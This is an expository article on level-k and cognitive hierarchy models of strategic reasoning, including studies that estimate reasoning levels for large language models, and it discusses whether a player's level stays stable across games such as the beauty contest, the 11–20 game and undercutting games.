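# Is a language model's level of strategic reasoning stable across games?

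## How a reasoning level is read from a choice in a game

Level-k reasoning is a model from behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play games. It describes a player by the number of steps of "I think that you think" behind a choice. A level-0 player ignores the opponents, a level-1 player responds to level-0 opponents, a level-2 player responds to level-1 opponents, and so on. Economists developed the model in the 1990s because people in experiments often depart from the predictions of standard game theory. Researchers now also apply it to large language models by giving them the same games to play. In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2025) estimated reasoning levels for six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Whether such an estimate describes a lasting property of a language model depends partly on how analysts get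 from a choice to a level.

### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

A game is a situation with fixed rules in which each player's payoff depends on what the others do. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what that player expects the others to do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so nobody gains by switching alone. This requires players to best-respond to their expectations and those expectations to be correct. Level-k models still assume that players best-respond, but their expectations can be wrong.

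The standard example is the beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to p times the average wins, where everyone knows p in advance. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers had to guess which faces other readers would find prettiest. When p is below 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game with students. In the first round with p = 2/3, the average guess was about 37, and nobody picked 0.

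Nagel's explanation starts from 50, which is the average of numbers picked at random and also a number that stands out. This starting point is the level-0 anchor. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and guesses 50 × p, a level-2 player expects everyone else to do that and guesses 50 × p × p, and in general:

level-k guess = 50 × p^k

With p = 2/3, the guesses for levels 0 to 3 are 50, 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8, and they continue towards 0 at higher levels. In Nagel's sessions with p = 1/2 and p = 2/3, almost half of the first-round guesses were near the level-1 or level-2 number, and few fell in the gap between them.

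The cognitive hierarchy model, from Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changes what a player expects. A level-2 player in Nagel's account thinks that everyone else is at level 1. A step-2 player in a cognitive hierarchy expects a mixture of step-0 and step-1 players. Camerer and colleagues suppose that the share of players who do k steps, f(k), follows a Poisson distribution, a common distribution for counts with a single parameter, tau (τ), equal to the average count:

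f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

A step-k player knows the relative shares of the lower steps but overlooks anyone at the same step or above. The player's belief about the share of step-h opponents is therefore a truncated Poisson distribution, rescaled to add up to 1:

g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)], for h = 0, …, k−1

When τ = 1.5, a step-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy model expects 40 percent of the others to be at step 0 and 60 percent at step 1. In a beauty contest with p = 2/3, the player expects their guesses to average 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7. The level-k formula gives 22.2 for level 2. The cognitive hierarchy guesses for steps 3 and 4 are 23.9 and 22.8, and those for higher steps level off at about 22.3 instead of falling to 0. A guess of 22 therefore fits level 2 in the level-k model but only a very high step in the cognitive hierarchy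 model.

Tau is the average number of reasoning steps estimated from a whole set of choices. Camerer and colleagues found that a tau of about 1.5 fits data from many games, though the estimates vary a good deal. In their beauty contest data sets, tau was 3.7 for game theorists and 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, which seems to reflect a difference between people. The game may also matter, since tau was 0.1 for students who played with p = 1.1, where the equilibrium lies at the top of the range. The model's designers point out that it doesn't require tau to stay the same from game to game.

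### Four other games

Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game to make steps of reasoning as easy as possible to count. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 shekels. The anchor is 20, the largest safe amount, so a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18 and a level-3 player for 17. Of 108 economics students in Tel Aviv, 6 percent asked for 20, 12 percent for 19, 30 percent for 18 and 32 percent for 17. Most of those who chose 17, 18 or 19 gave the matching chain of reasoning when asked afterwards to explain their choice. These explanations are better evidence than the choices alone, since a student could have picked 18 on a whim.

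*On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2014) uses an undercutting game that works in a similar way but presents the payoffs as a table. In one version, two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the other by picking exactly one less, as long as the other's number is 4 or lower. If the other's number is 5, 6 or 7, the winning pick is 4. A level-1 player picks 4, which is the best choice against an opponent who picks at random because it beats three of the seven numbers. A level-2 player picks 3, a level-3 player picks 2, and players at every higher level pick 1, which is also the equilibrium choice.

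In the two-person guessing game from Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), each player has a range of permitted numbers and a personal target. A player earns more the closer the guess is to the target times the opponent's guess. If the best guess falls outside the permitted range, the player picks the nearest end of the range. Suppose one player may guess from 100 to 500 with a target of 0.7, and the opponent from 300 to 900 with a target of 1.3. A level-1 player expects the midpoint of the opponent's range, 600, and guesses 0.7 × 600 = 420. A level-1 opponent likewise expects 300 and guesses 1.3 × 300 = 390, so a level-2 player guesses 0.7 × 390 = 273. A level-2 opponent guesses 1.3 × 420 = 546, so a level-3 player guesses 0.7 × 546, or about 382. Unlike in the beauty contest, a lower guess need not mean deeper reasoning.

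Kneeland (2015) infers a player's level from a pattern of choices in a ring game. Four players form a ring, and each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's, with player 1 following player 4. Player 4 has a dominant action, one that gives the highest payoff whatever player 1 does. Each subject plays every position in two versions of the game, which differ only in player 4's payoffs, so that a different action is dominant in each. A level-1 player switches action only in position 4, where their own payoffs change. A level-2 player expects player 4 to switch and so also switches in position 3. A level-3 player also switches in position 2, and a level-4 player switches in all four positions. The analyst needs to know only that a level-0 player's action is the same in both versions, not what it is.

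| Game | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty contest, p = 2/3 | 50 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 14.8 | 0 |
| Two-person guessing game, example above | 300 or random | 420 | 273 | 382 | 210 |
| 11–20 game | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | a random mix of 15 to 20 |
| Undercutting game, numbers 1 to 7 | random | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ring game, positions where the player switches | no pattern | 4 | 3 and 4 | 2 to 4 | all |

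### One player, two readings

Suppose a player guesses 22 in a beauty contest with p = 2/3 and asks for 18 in the 11–20 game. Both choices count as level 2 under the level-k model. The player then plays the 11–20 game against a new opponent and asks for 20, which counts as level 0.

The player may have thought less the second time, or may only have changed their belief about the opponent. Asking for 19 instead of 20 gives up one certain shekel for a chance at 20 more, so it pays only if the opponent asks for 20 with a probability above 5 percent. Asking for 18 pays only if the probability of a 19 is above 10 percent, asking for 17 only if the probability of an 18 is above 15 percent, and so on. A player who works through all of this and finds none of these probabilities high enough will take the safe 20. Arad and Rubinstein report that students who asked for 20 typically explained that, whatever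 lower amount they chose, they thought they were unlikely to meet someone who asked for exactly one shekel more.

The problem may instead lie in how the game measures reasoning levels. Nobody can undercut a request of 11, so the best response to 11 is 20. Since 11 is the level-9 request, 20 is the choice of level 10 as well as level 0. Hardly anyone reasons that far in practice, but the coding rule assigns level 0 to every request of 20, whatever the reasoning behind it.

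### The choice of anchor

The number of steps also depends on where the analyst starts counting. If p = 2/3, a guess of 22 is 3.7 steps down from 100, so the nearest whole level is 4, instead of 2 when counting from 50. Nagel considered starting from 100 and rejected it for most subjects, partly because it cannot explain the guesses when p = 4/3. In the sessions with p = 1/2, though, both starting points describe the guesses equally well, and starting from 100 adds one step to every count.

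The anchor matters even more when a group plays repeatedly. In one of Nagel's sessions with p = 2/3, the median guess fell from 33 to 10 over four rounds. Counted from 50, that is a rise from level 1 to level 4. Nagel counted from the previous round's average, which the players had just seen, and found that the most common level across her sessions with p below 1 stayed at 2. The players may have been learning what the others did without reasoning more deeply.

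Arad and Rubinstein cite a hide-and-seek game, in which one player hides something and the other looks for it. Crawford and Iriberri had fitted a level-k model to the choices and found many players at levels 3 and 4. Penczynski later examined players' arguments and found that they did not share a starting point and that few players reasoned more than two steps from their own. The model's good statistical fit therefore did not guarantee that players had reasoned as it describes.

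The choice of anchor matters less in some games. In the 11–20 game, a level-1 player asks for 19 whether level 0 is assumed to always ask for 20 or to ask for a random amount, because 19 is the best response to both. In the undercutting game, according to Georganas and colleagues, changing the anchor raises or lowers all players' levels together, so their ranking stays the same.

### Estimating a level from many choices

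People make slips and round numbers off, so analysts usually combine several choices and allow for error. They usually do this by maximum likelihood, which means calculating how probable the observed choices would be at each possible level and assigning the player the level that makes them most probable. For example, if a player picks 3, 3, 4 and 3 in four plays of the undercutting game above, level 2 fits better than level 1, because the player would have made one mistake at level 2 and three at level 1.

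Georganas and colleagues estimate a level separately for each person. For each level above 0, their formula puts a weight ε on the exact choice that the level predicts. It spreads the remaining weight over the other choices in proportion to exp(λ × expected payoff), so mistakes that lose little payoff are more likely than mistakes that lose a lot. The larger λ is, the more the payoffs matter. A level-0 player picks every option with equal probability. For each level, they multiply the probabilities of the person's choices across games and find the ε and λ that make the product largest. They then compare these largest products across levels.

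The method is biased toward classifying players as level 1 or as the equilibrium type. A level-1 player expects the opponent to choose at random, so in the guessing games many guesses earn that player nearly the same expected payoff, and the formula assigns them all a fairly high probability. For higher levels, it concentrates the probability on a narrow range of guesses. Georganas and colleagues note that even random guesses would therefore often count as level 1. The equilibrium type gets a similar advantage because its predicted choice often lies at the edge of the permitted range, where errors can go in only one direction.

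Kader and Lee give a language model each prompt 100 times, independently, and treat the answers much like those of 100 human subjects. They then use maximum likelihood to estimate the share of answers at each level and, separately, the value of tau. These estimates describe variation within one model rather than across people. A model that always reasons two steps and a model that alternates between one and three can have a similar tau, although the difference matters for predicting the next answer.

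### Capacity and realised level

Even an accurate estimate of a player's level may not show how many steps of reasoning the player is capable of. Georganas and colleagues distinguish a player's capacity, the largest number of steps the player could carry out in a given game, from the realised level, the number the player actually uses. The realised level can be lower than capacity because it also depends on what the player expects of the opponent. Three players with capacities of 2, 3 and 4 who all expect a level-1 opponent will make the same level-2 choice.

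Stopping the reasoning early is often sensible. In Nagel's sessions with p = 2/3, the winning guess was about 25, close to the level-2 guess, and a player who had reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost. Stopping early also made sense for the Tel Aviv students. Given the requests they made, asking for 17 would have earned 23 shekels on average, more than any other request, while asking for 15 would have earned about 16. Six students wrote that the chain of reasoning runs down to 11 and then returns to 20, but still went no further than three steps.

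Manning and Horton (2026) used the 11–20 game to simulate human players with a language model. In *General Social Agents*, they likewise note that the best choice depends on a player's abilities and also on beliefs about how others will reason. A low estimate for a language model is therefore ambiguous, because the model may be unable to take another step or may expect that its opponents will not take one. In the beauty contest, Kader and Lee first asked each model for its best response to given choices by the others. All six models answered appropriately, which rules out the simple explanation that they could not take even a single step. It does not show that they could build a longer chain of steps on their own.

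A single choice in one game cannot separate a player's reasoning ability from its beliefs about the other players, or either of these from the analyst's assumption about what a level-0 player does. Testing the same players in a second game can help show whether the estimated level describes a player in general or only in that game. Each player's level may stay the same, the levels may change while the players' ranking does not, or the levels in the two games may be unrelated.

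## What a stable level would predict, and why levels might move

A player's level can change between games and still be stable, if the changes follow a pattern that lets an analyst predict the player's next choices. For example, players might all reason less deeply in a harder game, or more deeply against a stronger opponent. Georganas and colleagues formulated five restrictions on how a player's level may change, some much stricter than others, so that experiments could test each one separately.

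### Five restrictions

In their framework, a player's level depends on the game and on a signal, which is what the player knows about the opponent. In their experiment, for example, players played against a random participant, the highest scorer on a set of quizzes, and the lowest scorer. The level of player i in game G with signal s is written k_i(G, s). Capacity may differ between games but not between signals, because the opponent's identity doesn't make a game easier to work through.

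The strictest restriction is a constant level:

k_i(G, s) = k_i(G′, s′) for all players, games and signals

Under this restriction, a level-2 player plays at level 2 in both easy and hard games and against both strong and weak opponents, so a single genuine change of level would violate it.

A level that is constant across games may still change with the signal:

k_i(G, s) = k_i(G′, s) for all players, games and signals

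Anne's level is absolutely persistent if it stays the same across games whenever she has the same information about her opponent. She may play level 3 against the top scorer and level 1 against the bottom scorer, provided that she does so in every game.

Constant ordering of players, or rank-order persistence, concerns only who has the higher level:

if k_i(G, s) ≥ k_j(G, s) for some G and s, then k_i(G′, s′) ≥ k_j(G′, s′) for all G′ and s′

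Everyone's level may drop by two in a difficult game, but Anne and Bob may not swap places.

Responsiveness to signals requires that, in every game, each player have a higher level with some signal about the opponent than with another. This rules out a player who ignores all information about the opponent. A player's level therefore can't be constant across signals, but for any given signal it can still be the same in every game.

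Consistent ordering of games compares games instead of players:

if k_i(G, s) ≥ k_i(G′, s) for some player i, then k_j(G, s) ≥ k_j(G′, s) for every player j

If the same games are harder for every player, Bob's level cannot rise between two games where Anne's drops from 3 to 1. Analysts can then rank the games by difficulty and expect a new player who reaches level 2 in the easier game to play at a lower level in the harder one.

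The table gives possible levels for Anne and Bob in two games, A and B, with the same signal throughout.

| Anne, A → B | Bob, A → B | Constant across games | Constant ordering of players | Consistent ordering of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 2 | 1 → 1 | holds | holds | holds |
| 3 → 2 | 2 → 1 | fails | holds | holds |
| 3 → 4 | 2 → 1 | fails | holds | fails |
| 4 → 1 | 3 → 2 | fails | fails | holds |
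| 2 → 1 | 1 → 2 | fails | fails | fails |
| 2 → 2 | 2 → 1 | fails | fails | fails |

In the last row, only Bob's level changes, by one step. This breaks constancy across games, and it also breaks the two ordering restrictions because of how they treat ties. If Anne and Bob tie in game A, each has a level at least as high as the other's, so constant ordering requires them to tie in game B too. Consistent ordering of games requires Bob's level to be the same in both games because Anne's is. Measured levels are small whole numbers, so ties are common, and a test that counts every broken tie as a violation will be very strict.

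The restrictions apply to people playing an unfamiliar game for the first time, but it is unclear which games count as unfamiliar. Georganas and colleagues suggest that a chess master may reach a higher level than a professional footballer in checkers, but a lower one in a game that resembles a penalty kick. The two players' ranking would then reflect their experience with similar games.

### What remains without a restriction

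If Anne's level can be any function of the game and the signal, her level-2 choice in one game doesn't help predict her choice in the next. The model then implies only that each choice matches some level or the equilibrium. In the undercutting game with numbers from 1 to 7, this rules out no choice, because a level-0 player who picks at random may choose any number. An analyst who can also choose the level-0 behaviour can fit any data perfectly by setting that behaviour equal to the choices people made.

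Georganas and colleagues don't conclude that levels have to be constant. A model of strategic reasoning can predict behaviour in a new game as long as the changes in level are predictable.

Predictions about a group require even less stability. Suppose half the players are at level 1 and half at level 2 in every game, but chance decides each time who is at which level. An analyst could predict the spread of choices in a new game but not Anne's choice. Camerer and colleagues found that a single tau for all their games fitted only slightly worse than a separate tau for each. This is evidence that the average level in a group is fairly stable, but it doesn't show whether individuals keep their levels.

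### The cost and value of another step

One reason for levels to move is that thinking takes effort, and some games reward the effort more than others. Alaoui and Penta (2016), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, model this as a comparison of costs and benefits. The cost of a step depends on the player's ability and on how hard the game is to think about, while its value depends on the payoffs. If c(k) is the cost of step k and v(k) its value, the player stops at the first k for which

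c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k+1) > v(k+1)

Suppose that the first four steps of reasoning take 1, 4, 9 and 16 units of effort, and that every step in a given game is worth the same number of units to the player. If a step is worth 5, the player takes two steps, because the third takes 9. If a step is worth 10, the player takes three, because the fourth takes 16. A rise from 5 to 8 still leaves the player at two steps, so higher stakes need not produce a higher level.

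The player looks only one step ahead, because nobody can weigh up a thought they haven't had yet. This matters when a game has a pattern that suddenly becomes clear. Suppose that the third step still costs 9 but reveals the pattern, so that each later step costs only 2. With a value of 8, the player stops after two steps, and with a value of 9, the player takes all the remaining steps. A small change in the stakes can therefore produce a very large change in the level. Alaoui and Penta don't assume that people carry out this calculation, only that they behave as if they did. *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2022) works out which conditions a person's decisions to stop thinking must meet to be described this way.

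The distinctive prediction is that raising the stakes in an otherwise identical game never reduces the depth of reasoning and sometimes increases it. Only differences between payoffs count, so adding the same amount to every payoff should not affect depth. The prediction applies only to games with the same actions and the same chain of best responses, which Alaoui and Penta call cognitively equivalent. For example, it covers a comparison of the 11–20 game with a bonus of 20 and the same game with a bonus of 80. It does not cover a comparison of chess for high stakes with the 11–20 game for low stakes, because each step of reasoning also takes more effort in chess.

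The theory therefore predicts little about a move from one game family to another unless the analyst adds assumptions about costs and values. Alaoui and Penta did this for Goeree and Holt's well-known collection of games. They set the model's single free parameter using one game and report that the predictions for the others were close to what people did.

Even within a game family, the theory allows some changes in how players rank. Suppose that Anne's first three steps of reasoning take 1, 4 and 9 units of effort, and Bob's take 2, 6 and 12. If each step is worth 5 units of effort, Anne takes two steps and Bob takes one. If each is worth 8, both take two. Anne never falls behind Bob, since each step takes her less effort, but the tie violates the strict form of constant ordering.

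Higher stakes can also change a player's choice without making them think more. With a bonus of 80 in the 11–20 game, asking for 19 earns more on average than asking for 20 if the opponent asks for 20 with a probability above 1.25 percent. With the original bonus, that threshold is 5 percent. A player who had considered 19 and rejected it might now choose it, and their estimated level would rise from 0 to 1 with no extra reasoning.

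### Beliefs about the opponent

Alaoui and Penta also distinguish the steps a player has worked through from the level the player chooses to play, which depends on the opponent. Against an opponent who seems more able, a player who has worked through three steps uses all of them but can't go further, because the player has not worked out what a level-3 opponent would do. In general:

level played = the smaller of (steps worked through) and (opponent's expected level + 1)

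If beliefs explain why levels move, a player's level should change when the opponent changes, even if the game and its payoffs stay the same. The level should also never exceed the number of steps the player has worked through. Stakes can also affect beliefs. If only the opponent's stakes rise, a player who considers the opponent weaker may expect deeper reasoning from the opponent and play at a higher level. A player who considers the opponent stronger won't change level, because they are already using every step available to them.

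A player's choice may also depend on what they think the opponent believes. In one of Alaoui and Penta's examples, a player has worked through five steps and thinks the opponent can manage three. The player would normally choose level 4. But if the player also thinks the opponent expects a level-1 choice, the player should expect the opponent to choose level 2, and so should choose level 3. The same person in the same game can therefore play level 3, 4 or 5, depending on these beliefs, without thinking any more or less deeply.

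Beliefs about how others reason are a less convincing explanation for changes in a player's level between very similar games. Players might expect others to reason differently in an auction than in a guessing game. But Cooper, Fatas and colleagues point out in an early draft of *Consistent Depth of Reasoning in Level-k Models* that there is no obvious reason for such beliefs to vary much when only a payoff parameter changes.

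### A toolbox of heuristics

People may not always use level-k reasoning. Georganas and colleagues, in a 2012 draft of their paper, suggest that players have several rules of thumb and that the setting triggers one or another. The idea comes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who describes the mind as having a toolbox of such rules. A payoff table, training or detailed instructions may prompt players to look for best responses. Costa-Gomes and Crawford, whose guessing-game data fit the level-k model better, gave their subjects longer instructions and a test on best responses.

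On this account, a player who seems to move from level 2 to level 1 may have switched to a rule that has no levels, but the analyst's method will still assign that player a level. In the guessing game with a range from 100 to 500, someone might pick 280 because it is near the middle, without thinking about the opponent, and still be close to the level-2 guess of 273. We would then have no reason to expect their level in this game to match their level in a game where they did reason step by step.

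The account makes two distinctive predictions. First, changing how a game is presented should change behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. Georganas and colleagues conjecture, for instance, that the level-k model would fit the undercutting game less well if its rows and columns were shuffled, because the numbers would no longer run in order. Second, changing the payoffs in a way that alters the best responses should have little effect on players whose heuristic doesn't involve best responses.

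The account's weakness is that it can explain almost any result after the fact. It is useful for prediction only when researchers can say in advance which features trigger which heuristic, and Georganas and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Ambiguity aversion

In *Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models* (2024), Cooper, Fatas and colleagues found that players often changed their depth of reasoning, both within and between classes of games. They argue that neither changing beliefs nor confusion easily explains these changes, and propose a model based on ambiguity aversion, a dislike of options whose odds are unknown.

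The 11–20 game shows how such a dislike might affect a level. Suppose a player is choosing between 18 and the safe 20, and believes the opponent will ask for 19 with a probability between 5 and 25 percent. At the midpoint of 15 percent, asking for 18 earns 18 + 0.15 × 20 = 21 on average, which is better than 20. A very ambiguity-averse player may instead judge each option by its worst case. At 5 percent, asking for 18 earns only 19 on average, so the player takes the safe 20. An analyst would then record level 0, even though the player had thought through two steps.

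In a game with no safe option, the same player might make the level-2 choice. Levels should therefore depend on how much uncertainty each choice involves, and they should move less when players know the odds. If the player above learned that exactly 15 percent of opponents ask for 19, they would no longer have that reason to avoid 18. Someone who chose 20 because they hadn't thought about the opponent might also switch after hearing this figure, so telling players the odds works best as a test for those who can already explain the chain of reasoning.

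### Different starting points

A player's estimated level may also change between games because the player starts from a different place, even if the number of steps stays the same. Suppose that the wording of a beauty contest with p = 2/3 makes the number 80 stand out. A player who starts there and takes two steps guesses 80 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 35.6. An analyst who assumes a starting point of 50 would record level 1 instead of level 2, because the guess is close to 50 × 2/3 = 33.3.

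Analysts could correct for this if they knew how level-0 players behave in each new game. In *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014) tested whether the same assumption about level 0 works in several games. In each game, two players choose from the same set of labelled boxes, where one label stands out, such as "love" among "hate", "detest" and "dislike". Both players win a coordination game if they choose the same box, and a discoordination game if they choose different boxes. In hide-and-seek, the seeker wins if the boxes match and the hider wins if they don't.

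Level-0 players ignore strategy, so the researchers assumed that they respond only to the labels and behave the same way in every role. In a coordination game, every higher level copies the most common level-0 choice. If coordinators mostly choose the odd box, level-0 players must favour it too, which determines the predicted choices for players in the other roles.

| Role | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
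|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | odd box | odd box | odd box | odd box |
| Discoordinator | another box | odd box | another box | odd box |
| Hider | another box | another box | odd box | odd box |
| Seeker | odd box | another box | another box | odd box |

At levels 1, 2 and 3, exactly one of the three roles below the coordinator chooses the odd box, and at level 4 all three do. If the mix of levels is the same in each role, these roles should choose the odd box at least a third of the time on average, whatever the mix.

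The experiment used 36 sets of labels, with 200 people playing hide-and-seek and 80 playing the other two games. Coordinators chose the odd box 79 percent of the time when there were four boxes and 76 percent when there were eight. The other roles averaged 22 percent with four boxes and 16 percent with eight. The model predicted averages of at least 31 and 28 percent for those roles, even after allowing for mistakes at the rate implied by the coordinators' choices. It could fit these results only if the level-0 choice differed between roles, but that choice would then depend on the strategic features that level-0 players are supposed to ignore.

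Vincent Crawford, whose hide-and-seek model with Nagore Iriberri was one of the study's targets, disputes this conclusion in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames* (2018). He argues that even naive players can tell a coordination game from hide-and-seek, so there is no reason to expect identical level-0 behaviour in both. He adds that players in coordination games often use team reasoning, looking for the rule that would be best if everyone followed it. In that case, the coordinators' choices don't reveal the level-0 anchor and can't be used to predict choices in the other roles.

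This is a strong objection to the test, but it doesn't make levels easier to compare across games, because analysts would still need a separate argument for the anchor in each kind of game. Crawford doubts that a general theory of what stands out is possible, but he and Iriberri applied their principles to two other games that resemble hide-and-seek, and he reports a good fit in one and a fairly good fit in the other. Wolff (2017), in *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, used four experiments to measure directly which options people find salient. The hide-and-seek model failed to explain behaviour with any of these measures as its anchor.

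A good fit is also weaker evidence when the analyst has some freedom to choose the anchor. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues distinguished 18 possible patterns in the hide-and-seek data by which option each role favoured and which role favoured its option more strongly. Plausible versions of Crawford and Iriberri's model could produce seven of them.

### Measurement noise

Estimated levels can move even when the player and the anchor stay the same. Suppose a player always reasons two steps, but slips and rounding make the estimate wrong 30 percent of the time. If the errors in two games are independent, both estimates will be correct only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of the time.

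Noise also weakens the correlation between players' levels in two games, an effect known as attenuation. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects lasting differences between players. Random errors spread out the estimates in each game but add nothing to what the two sets of estimates have in common. The result is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability in game A × reliability in game B)

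With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the observed correlation is about

0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.36

Even a perfect true correlation would appear as only 0.45. An observed correlation of 0.36 may therefore reflect strong persistence measured poorly or weak persistence measured well. This much noise would still rarely hide the relationship completely in a sample of about 100 players. Georganas and colleagues found no correlation between their two game families in a sample of 116, so noise alone could explain their result only if their estimates were much less reliable than in this example.

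The formula assumes that errors in one game are unrelated to errors in the other. If a habit such as rounding to the nearest ten affects a player's choices in both games, the observed correlation can be too high instead of too low. Reliability also depends on who takes part. If almost everyone in a group reasons two steps, the players have few lasting differences, and even a precise measure will have low reliability in that group.

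Researchers can estimate the noise by repeating the same game without feedback. If noise explains all the movement, levels should change about as much between two plays of one game as between two different games that measure levels equally well. People may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes the measure look more reliable than it is. This problem doesn't arise with language models when each run starts in a new context, as in Kader and Lee's 100 independent runs of each prompt.

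## The same people in several games

Researchers can test whether a level of strategic reasoning is a trait of the player by having the same people play several kinds of games. In experiments in Ohio and in Valencia, most students changed level from one kind of game to another. Earlier studies reported more stable levels, but they compared more similar games and used more lenient criteria.

### Levels in two game families

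Georganas and colleagues had 116 undergraduates at Ohio State University play four undercutting games and six two-person guessing games. Three of the guessing games were the other three with the players' roles reversed. In each game, every student made one choice against a random participant, one against the top quiz scorer and one against the bottom quiz scorer, for a total of 30 choices. They received no feedback between games and could go back up to four times to revise their choices. Each student earned money for four randomly selected choices.

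The researchers estimated one level per student for each game family by pooling the games in it. They also assigned a level to each choice so they could compare games within a family. The possible levels were 0, 1, 2, 3 and an equilibrium type.

Against random opponents, 28 percent of the students were at level 1 in the undercutting games, 27 percent were at level 2 and 35 percent were equilibrium types. In the guessing games, half were at level 1, 10 percent at level 2, 10 percent at level 3 and 28 percent were equilibrium types. A student's level in one family of games did not help predict the level in the other. Of the 31 students at level 2 in the undercutting games, only 5 were at level 2 in the guessing games, while 16 were at level 1. Students who were at level 1 or equilibrium types in the undercutting games spread out in much the same way.

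Some players will keep their level by chance, because a few levels are very common. If half of a group is at level 1 in each of two games, a quarter will be at level 1 in both even when the levels are unrelated. Georganas and colleagues therefore calculated how often players kept the same level and compared the result with 10,000 simulations in which levels were random. The table gives their results and those from their reanalysis of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing-game data. The last column measures how often two players swap places in the ranking, where 1 is the value expected by chance.

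| Comparison | Same level | Same level by chance | Switch ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% | 0.29 |
| Between two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% | 0.89 |
| Between two guessing games, Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data | 41.9% | 32.3% | 0.55 |
| Between the two families, pooled estimates | 27.3% | 29.4% | 1.10 |

Predicting that people would keep the same level across the families of games was slightly less accurate than chance, and the difference was well within the range the simulations produced (p = 0.68). The correlation for categories was 0.18, which is also compatible with no relationship (p = 0.56).

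Levels were much more stable within the undercutting games. None of the 10,000 simulations reached the observed 57.6 percent. But the games were very similar. In three of the four, levels 1, 2 and 3 correspond to the same numbers, 4, 3 and 2, so a student who simply repeated a number would have stayed at the same level.

Within the guessing games, the result differed significantly from chance (p = 0.003) but was of little use for prediction. The mix of levels also varied widely, with level 0 accounting for less than 1 percent of students in one guessing game and 43 percent in another. In the second game, many students picked numbers in the upper half of their range, although players at any level above 0 would pick from the lower half. Only 14 percent of guesses exactly matched the number predicted for any level above 0 or for the equilibrium type.

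Levels this unreliable could hardly correlate with anything, so the missing correlation between the families does not necessarily mean that students changed levels from one family to the other. They may have had a fairly stable level in the undercutting games and not reasoned in levels at all in the guessing games. Either way, an analyst could not have predicted a student's guesses from that student's undercutting level.

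### Rankings of players and games

Players could change level between games and still keep the same ranking. To test this, Georganas and colleagues looked at every pair of students and counted how often the one with the higher level in one game had the lower level in another. They left out pairs who tied in either game. The switch ratio is the number of pairs who switched order divided by the number who kept it.

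Between the two families, 25.0 percent of pairs swapped places and 22.7 percent kept their order. So if Anne had a higher level than Bob in the undercutting games, Bob was slightly more likely than Anne to have the higher level in the guessing games. The simulations rarely produced such a result by chance (p = 0.023), but the difference is small, and the researchers don't explain why rankings would reverse.

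Within the undercutting games, 45.3 percent of pairs kept their order and 13.2 percent swapped, so the ratio of swapped to kept pairs was 0.29. That is far below 1 but above the 0.09 that the researchers would expect if levels never changed. Even then, some false swaps would occur because level-0 players play randomly. In the guessing games, almost as many pairs swapped as kept their order. Rankings were stable only in the games where levels were also stable, so predicting an order instead of a level gained little.

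The researchers also tested whether games have a consistent order of difficulty. When two students both changed level between the families, they moved in opposite directions about as often as in the same direction. The undercutting games showed some agreement, but it came from one game in which 44 percent of students played the equilibrium, compared with 28 or 29 percent in the others.

### Quiz scores and stronger opponents

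If a level reflects a general ability, other measures of that ability should help predict it. The students in Ohio took five quizzes before the games:

- ten questions from a practice test by Mensa, the society for people with high IQs
- a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes, on which adults with autism tend to do poorly
- a memory test with strings of digits
- the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions whose intuitive answer is often wrong
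- a takeover problem, in which any positive bid for a company loses money on average

Georganas and colleagues compared the scores of students at different levels, separately for each quiz and each game family. Only two of the ten comparisons showed a significant difference. If quiz scores were unrelated to levels and the comparisons were independent, two or more significant differences would occur about 9 percent of the time.

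In the undercutting games, students at levels 0 and 1 did worse on the eye test, which makes sense if they found it harder to think about what others were thinking. In the guessing games, students at level 2 scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test than students at level 3 or equilibrium types, which is odd if a higher level means better reasoning. But level 2 was also the most profitable level, because most of the other students were at level 1. The Cognitive Reflection Test was the only quiz that predicted earnings, so it may have identified students who played well, regardless of how they reasoned.

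Studies of the beauty contest have found a clearer link between cognitive ability and level of reasoning. In 2009, Terence Burnham and colleagues reported that people who scored higher on a 20-minute test of cognitive ability guessed lower numbers, while the average guess of low scorers was close to 50. David Gill and Victoria Prowse also found that people with higher ability reasoned at higher levels. But a 2012 study by De Sousa and colleagues found no link between chess players' ratings and how likely they were to play strategically. Ability may help people reason further in some games without giving them a level that carries over to others.

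Students also learned something about their opponents from the quiz scores. In the undercutting games, students played at higher levels against the top scorer than against the bottom scorer (p = 0.039), with more equilibrium play and less play at levels 1 and 2. In the guessing games, the opponent made no detectable difference. Neither a student's own quiz scores nor their level predicted whether they would adjust to the opponent. Equilibrium players changed least, and Georganas and colleagues suspect that some of them choose the equilibrium regardless of the opponent.

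### Detecting a change without estimating a level

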